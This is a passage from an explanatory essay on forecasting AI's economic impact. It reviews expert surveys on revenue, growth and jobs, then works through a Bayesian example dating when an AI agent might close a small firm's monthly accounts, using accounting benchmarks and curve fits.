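| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
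| Share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey's revenue figure was out of date because part of it came from August 2024. Epoch AI puts revenue at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the corrected figure. The old baseline therefore explains less than a quarter of the error, and the rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

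The blog Planned Obsolescence registered its own forecasts in December 2024 and reports the same pattern. They were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, the opposite of the error people usually attribute to AI enthusiasts.

Revenue is evidence that customers will pay for AI, but it doesn't measure how much work AI does or whether anyone loses a job. Even $30.4 billion is only about 0.1% of US GDP, and some of it came from other countries. Forecasters could therefore be off by a factor of two on revenue and still be right that AI has barely changed the economy.

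LEAP's questions about work are closer to what a forecaster wants to know. The median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. Murphy and colleagues showed the panel a current value of 2%, but a later version of the source raised it to 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 6.6%. The forecast is a ninefold rise from the first figure but only a little more than a fourfold rise from the second. If the starting value is this uncertain, it will also be hard to judge the forecast's accuracy.

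*Introducing LEAP* reports that the median expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. That implies a noticeable loss relative to trend, but far less than Amodei warned of in May 2025, when he said AI could push unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. Experts also expect recent entrants to remain about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some respondents blamed AI for the drop and others blamed the wider economy, so even a correct forecast would be weak evidence about AI.

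The most detailed economic forecasts come from the survey Karger and colleagues ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents predicted economic outcomes first without assuming a particular pace of AI progress, then assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

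| Group | Annual GDP growth expected, 2025–2029 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Growth in 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

All the groups expected growth only slightly above the roughly 2% in typical official forecasts, even though each put most of its probability on moderate or rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarizes the economists' reasons: earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centers take years to build, and an aging population slows growth. If AI progress is rapid, the economists expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, with about half of the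 drop due to AI.

The economists were very unsure about the rapid scenario. Their typical 80% range for growth around 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. The sample was small and self-selected. Only about 3% of invited experts completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this, but it made little difference.

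Readers can easily misunderstand such scenario forecasts. In LEAP, the institute first reported that experts gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance, but it had asked them what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% would choose it and that most would choose another, the average answer would be 23%, but the probability that the panel would favor rapid progress would be zero. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed this out on the Effective Altruism Forum.

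Karger and colleagues also found that most of the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes in their survey was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that people mostly agree on the economics and differ over how capable AI will become. If Karger and colleagues are right, even perfect forecasts of benchmark scores would leave most of the dispute about growth and jobs unresolved.

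None of this establishes that forecasters overestimate AI's economic effect. Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists was a clear overestimate, but people remember failed predictions by famous researchers. Adamczewski says he would have made a similar error about GPQA, but he had not written down a forecast. Among the surveys' scored forecasts, revenue is the closest to an economic effect, and forecasters underestimated it. Most of the surveys' forecasts of growth and employment can't be scored until 2030 or later, and Acemoglu's ten-year estimate can't be scored until about 2034. Even then, his figure will be hard to check, because official statistics can't distinguish an extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year from none. A sustained extra percentage point a year, however, would show that his estimate was far too low.

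A forecaster can underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate its immediate economic effect, yet still predict the right date for an economic change. Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster expected AI to take ten years to reach some score and one more year to change an occupation. If AI reached the score in three years but the occupation took another eight to change, both estimates would be wrong, but the predicted year, 2031, would be right. Scoring only the date would hide both errors. Karger and colleagues asked about AI progress and its economic effects separately, so in 2030 researchers will be able to see which of the two each group misjudged.

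## Turning the evidence into a probability and a date

A forecaster can learn only from a forecast precise enough to score later. In this worked example, the forecaster estimates the probability that, by the end of 2027, an AI agent will close a small firm's monthly accounts without correction. All the probabilities are illustrative, but some are based partly on published tests of AI on accounting exams and bookkeeping.

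To close a month's accounts, a bookkeeper records the transactions, checks them against bank statements, adds costs that haven't been billed yet, and produces final figures. In this example, the answer is yes if an agent closes three months in a row and a reviewing accountant finds nothing to change.

The choice of firm matters too. Moriarity (2026), in *Claude is my accountant now*, asked Anthropic's Claude Code to balance a year of books for a business with one checking account and one account for customers' payments. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* describes a much harder case, an invented law firm with 90 files, money held in trust for clients, and profits to divide among partners. An agent could handle a business like Moriarity's well before it could handle the law firm. The example assumes a firm somewhere between the two.

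The forecaster starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. That figure already reflects how capable AI models are in general.

### An exam pass and a work sample

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 result in which GPT-4, given ten sample questions with answers in its prompts, averaged 85.1% across four US exams, for public accountants, management accountants, internal auditors and tax agents. Any leading agent should therefore pass such an exam now. The forecaster might put the probability of a pass at 0.99 if an agent will close the accounts by the end of 2027 and 0.90 if none will. The likelihood ratio is then 1.1, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.275 and the forecast from 20% to about 22%. Even this rise may be too large. If the probability of a pass were 0.98 when no agent will close the accounts by then, the forecast would stay at about 20%.

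A forecaster can learn more from work samples. Benchek and colleagues gave nine models 160 month-end tasks at ten invented companies. The requests were short and left out the method, and the agent had to find an average of 7.5 files for each task. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria.

Models fully solved tasks much less often. Each model tried every task eight times. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 fully solved 21.5% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, and no model solved more than 2.6% on all eight tries. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that 58% of the tasks were never solved by any model. Roughly seven in ten failures by the top three models were reasoning errors. For instance, a model might notice a discrepancy early on and then leave it out of the final entry.

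The 2.6% probably understates how reliable the models are. An AI judge graded the answers, and when Benchek and colleagues compared it with experts, it wrongly rejected about 2.6% of the criteria that an answer had met. If those errors were independent, then with nearly 14 criteria per task, a perfect answer would get full marks only about 70% of the time, and eight perfect answers in a row would all get full marks only about 6% of the time. The judge's errors probably cluster on a few unclear criteria, which would make the effect smaller. But grading errors can't explain why, on most tasks, every model failed every try.

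The top score has since risen to 71.5%, but this isn't comparable with July's 56.4% because Mercor now uses 100 tasks instead of 160. Mercor also reports that the best models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports that the accounting software company DualEntry tested 19 models on 101 bookkeeping workflows, and the best was 77.3% accurate. DualEntry benefits from a mediocre result because it sells the kind of controls that it says AI needs.

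The test closest to the question is AccountingBench, which the AI company Penrose built in 2025 from a year of one real business's records. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* says the popular models of the time failed it. Those models are now old, but the test has the right format because each month's accounts start from the previous month's balances.

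Suppose a work-sample result counts as good if an agent fully completes at least half of a set of unseen month-end tasks on its first try. If an agent will close the accounts by the deadline, the forecaster gives a good result a probability of 0.60. Such an agent could still fall short because the benchmark's companies may be more complicated than the firm in question, and the judge may reject good work. If no agent will close the accounts by the deadline, the probability is 0.15, since an agent could do well on separate tasks and still fail to close the accounts for a whole month.

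| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 0.25 | 20% |
| Agent passes an accountancy exam | 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1 | 0.275 | 22% |
| Agent also gets a good work-sample result | 0.60 / 0.15 = 4 | 1.1 | 52% |
| Agent passes the exam but misses on the work sample | 0.40 / 0.85 = 0.47 | 0.13 | 11% |

The published results so far count as a miss under this definition. A forecaster whose 20% did not already account for them would now lower it to about 11%. The rest of the example assumes that a new agent gets a good result this month.

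### Results that share a cause

The jump to 52% is too large. Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each one already takes the earlier evidence into account:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(A | yes) / P(A | no) × P(B | yes, A) / P(B | no, A)

Here A is everything the forecaster already knew about the agent, and B is the new result. If the agent's general scores are high, a good work-sample result is more likely, whether or not the agent can close a firm's accounts.

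Scores in different fields move together closely. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that the model scores 166 overall on Epoch AI's index of general capability, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. These gaps of two to four points are small next to the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A forecaster who knew only the overall score would have expected strong results in both fields.

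The exam also overlaps with the work sample, but it added so little that counting it twice hardly matters. A bigger problem is that the 20% already reflected the agent's general ability. After accounting for that ability, the forecaster might raise the probability of a good work-sample result from 0.60 to 0.70 if the answer is yes, and from 0.15 to 0.35 if it is no. The ratio of the two probabilities then falls from 4 to 2, the odds become 0.55, and the forecast falls from 52% to about 35%.

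A forecaster who can't estimate these probabilities directly can give the result less weight. Giving it half weight means taking the square root of its likelihood ratio, which also turns 4 into 2.

The error grows with the number of results. If n results are equally correlated, a reasonable correction is:

combined ratio = (LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ)^(1 / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

ρ is the correlation between the results among agents for which the answer is the same. The formula is exact if scores follow normal distributions with the same spread and correlation in both cases. Suppose the agent does well on three work-sample benchmarks, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, and the forecast beforehand is 22%.

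| Correlation between the results | Forecast after all three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.46 | 71% |
| 0.73 | 60% |
| 1 | 52% |

The 0.73 is Epoch AI's median correlation between benchmarks, and 0.46 is the correlation that would remain after controlling for release date if it accounted for half the variation in scores. Neither is exactly the ρ in the formula, but they show that three good results can be much weaker evidence than they seem.

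Several reports of one result should count as one piece of evidence. Two results from the same set of tasks, such as an average score and a pass rate, are nearly as dependent as two reports of one result.

### Turning 35% into a date

A probability for one deadline also implies something about other dates. About 13 months remain until the end of 2027. If the chance that an agent first succeeds is the same each month, then:

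P(success within t months) = 1 − e^(−λt)

A 35% chance over 13 months makes λ about 0.033 per month, and the probability reaches 50% after 21 months, in September 2028.

A constant monthly chance is pessimistic if agents keep improving. If the monthly chance instead starts at zero and rises steadily, t² replaces t in the formula, and the probability reaches 50% in April 2028. So a forecaster who gives a 35% probability by the end of 2027 should have a median date in 2028. If they give 2035 as their median, they have probably made a mistake or expect progress to stall.

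These formulas only make a forecaster's dates consistent with each other. Benchmark trends can supply separate evidence about timing.

### Fitting a curve to the Remote Labor Index

The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of freelance projects, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, as Import AI reports. A rate can't exceed 100%, so forecasters often fit the S-shaped logistic curve. On this curve the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount each month:

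ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + k × t

The left side is −3.66 at 2.5% and −1.65 at 16.1%. It rose by 2.01 in about eight months, so k is 0.25 per month. The left side is zero at 50%, and rising from −1.65 to zero at that rate takes 1.65 / 0.25, or about 6.6 months. The curve therefore reaches 50% in January 2027.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a later result for that model of 41.3%, which matches 99 of 240 projects. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, dates the result to November 9. The July curve implied a score of about 35% for that day. The 95% interval for 99 successes in 240 is about 35% to 48%, so the curve was slightly low, but the error could be mostly chance.

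The forecast would have looked much worse a day earlier, on November 8. The best score on the Scale Labs leaderboard was then 21.25%, for Claude Opus 5.5, with GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, both far below the curve. Fable 5.2 then nearly doubled the record. Because records rise in steps, how well a smooth curve fits can depend on whether the forecaster checks it just before or just after a release.

An exponential curve through the same two early points implied 42% for November 9, even closer to the actual result, but it passes 100% by the following March. Hinchcliffe warns that the record's doubling time of about three months is a feature of a bounded score and may not continue. A straight line through the two points would not reach 50% until about March 2028.

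### How easily the date moves

The table shows what happens to the date when one input to the logistic curve changes.

| Input | Date the curve reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| Original fit, 2.5% to 16.1% | January 2027 |
| True rate at launch was 1.2% | November 2026 |
| True rate at launch was 5.3% | May 2027 |
| July's setup would have doubled the launch score to 5% | May 2027 |
| Only 68% of projects can ever pass | March 2027 |
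| No more than 50% of projects can ever pass | Never |
| Launch score and the record on November 8 (21.3%) | Around June 2027 |
| July score and the record on November 8 | Early 2028 |
| Launch score and the record on November 9 (41.3%) | December 2026 |

The start point matters so much because it rests on six successful projects. Six successes in 240 give a 95% interval of about 1.2% to 5.3%. These two rates differ by only about four percentage points, but the dates they produce are six months apart. Errors at the other end of the curve matter less. Using the worst case of 14.6% that The Decoder reported for July would delay the date by less than a month.

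Some of the measured progress came from a better setup, which can't improve at the same rate forever. At launch, agents had a budget of $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The July tests allowed more money and used a stronger scaffold. The doubling in the table is a guess, because nobody seems to have rerun the launch agents in the new setup.

In accounting tests, the setup can affect scores a lot or very little. A scaffold designed for accounting raised APEX-Accounting scores by only 1.2 percentage points on average. But increasing the budget from $1 to $50 per task raised the share of criteria that Fable 5 met from 11.8% to 56.4%, while Muse Spark 1.1 barely improved with a larger budget. A forecaster comparing scores from two dates should look for ones obtained with the same scaffold and budget.

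The ceiling is the hardest input to estimate. An agent as skilled as the freelancers would sometimes produce worse work than the freelancer it is compared with, and evaluators sometimes reject good work. In METR's study of software fixes, maintainers approved only 68% of human-written fixes that their projects had already accepted. If the same were true of freelance projects, an agent as good as a professional would level off near 68%, although a better one could score higher. To include a ceiling L, the forecaster replaces p / (1 − p) with p / (L − p). Early scores contain almost no information about L, because curves with very different ceilings look alike while scores are low.

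All these dates are for a 50% success rate, and most employers need more than that. With the November result included, the curve reaches 90% in August 2027 and 99% in May 2028, if there is no ceiling. These later dates are even less reliable, since a few impossible projects or faulty judgments would make 99% unattainable.

None of these dates applies to the accounting question either, because the Remote Labor Index consists largely of design, media and technical projects and leaves out work that needs direct contact with a client. Here it mainly shows how fast agents are improving at finishing whole projects. A better curve would use the share of month-end tasks that agents fully complete, measured on the same tasks at several dates. Mercor's scores from July and now can't be used for this because the set of tasks changed.

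### Why whole jobs come later than their tasks

A month-end close consists of many steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the accounts wrong. If there are n independent steps and the agent gets each one right with probability q, then:

P(all correct) = qⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a ten-step task without error about 60% of the time. The question requires success three months in a row, and a firm that wanted to stop checking the agent would need a much longer run of successes.

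| Success on each step | One month (10 steps) | Three months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 89% |

If a month's work took ten steps and an agent had the 77.3% accuracy from DualEntry's test on each one, it would finish the month without an error about 8% of the time.

Errors probably cluster, as they do on the benchmarks, so error-free months are more common than the formula implies. But an unnoticed error can also carry into later months. If the agent records a January bill twice, the February accounts start from a wrong balance, even if all the February work is correct.

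Agents can also check their own work. If a check finds and fixes a share c of the errors, then:

remaining error rate per step = (1 − q) × (1 − c)

A check that catches 80% of errors turns a 95% success rate per step into 99%, which raises the chance of an error-free month from 60% to 90%. Bookkeeping suits this kind of check better than most office work because bank statements provide an independent record. The check is less useful when a wrong entry still balances, for example when an agent records a repair as new equipment.

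A job also contains work that no task list covers well. Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of freelance projects but fell short of Epoch AI's employee standard when Hong tested it on tasks where it had to gather its own context.

When AI takes over some tasks, people spend more of their time on the others. Suppose a bookkeeper spends 20 hours a month on one firm. Entering and matching transactions takes 14 hours, and the other six go to chasing receipts, asking the owner about odd payments and deciding how to treat them. If an agent does the 14 hours of routine work and the bookkeeper needs two hours to review it, the firm takes eight hours of the bookkeeper's time. The bookkeeper can then serve two and a half times as many firms, and three quarters of the remaining work is work the agent couldn't do.

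Even with a perfect agent that needed no review, the bookkeeper would still need at least six hours while those other tasks remained. Employers may still need fewer bookkeepers if the number of firms that want one doesn't grow as fast as each bookkeeper's output. So a forecaster should give separate dates for when agents will close accounts without correction and when the occupation will disappear.

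### When to revise

This table shows how far various results should move the forecast. Each update starts from 22%, the probability after the exam result, and uses one new result on its own. The likelihood ratios are again illustrative.

| New result | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| An agent closes one month of a real firm's books, and a reviewer finds nothing to change | 10 | 73% |
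| An agent fully completes half of an unseen set of month-end tasks on the first try | 2 | 35% |
| The record on the Remote Labor Index rises well above its trend | 1.3 | 26% |
| The average score rises on the same accounting tasks, with few more of them finished | 1.2 | 25% |
| An agent passes another accountancy exam, or sets a record in mathematics | About 1 | 22% |
| Two new generations of models finish no more month-end tasks than the last one | 1/3 | 8% |

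Forecasters should make large revisions only for results that would be surprising if the answer were no. One such result would be an agent keeping a real firm's books for a month without errors, provided it had not seen the books before and nobody chose the best of many attempts. Repeated success on the same tasks would also be strong evidence, since the best models rarely manage it now. Conversely, if general scores rose for a year but agents finished no more bookkeeping, that would suggest that general progress doesn't supply the missing ability.

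Results the forecaster expected should hardly change the forecast. Someone who used the July curve had expected about 35% on the Remote Labor Index by November, so the 41.3% score should raise their forecast only slightly. Someone who had become more pessimistic while the record stood at 21.3% should reverse most of that change. Neither should react to a score that rose only because the tasks, scaffold or budget changed.

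The forecaster can check these numbers for consistency. With the forecast at 22%, the original probabilities imply about a 25% chance of a good work-sample result, which would raise the forecast to 52%, and a 75% chance of a miss, which would lower it to 11%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 22% again. A forecaster who expects the next model to raise the forecast on average should therefore raise it now.

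The forecast should also fall as the deadline approaches without a success, even if there is no bad news. A forecast of 35% in December 2026 should drop by June 2027, if nothing relevant has happened, to about 21% if the monthly chance of success is constant, or about 29% if it has been rising. A new model may well justify a higher figure by then, but the forecaster should adjust upward from the lower figure rather than from 35%.
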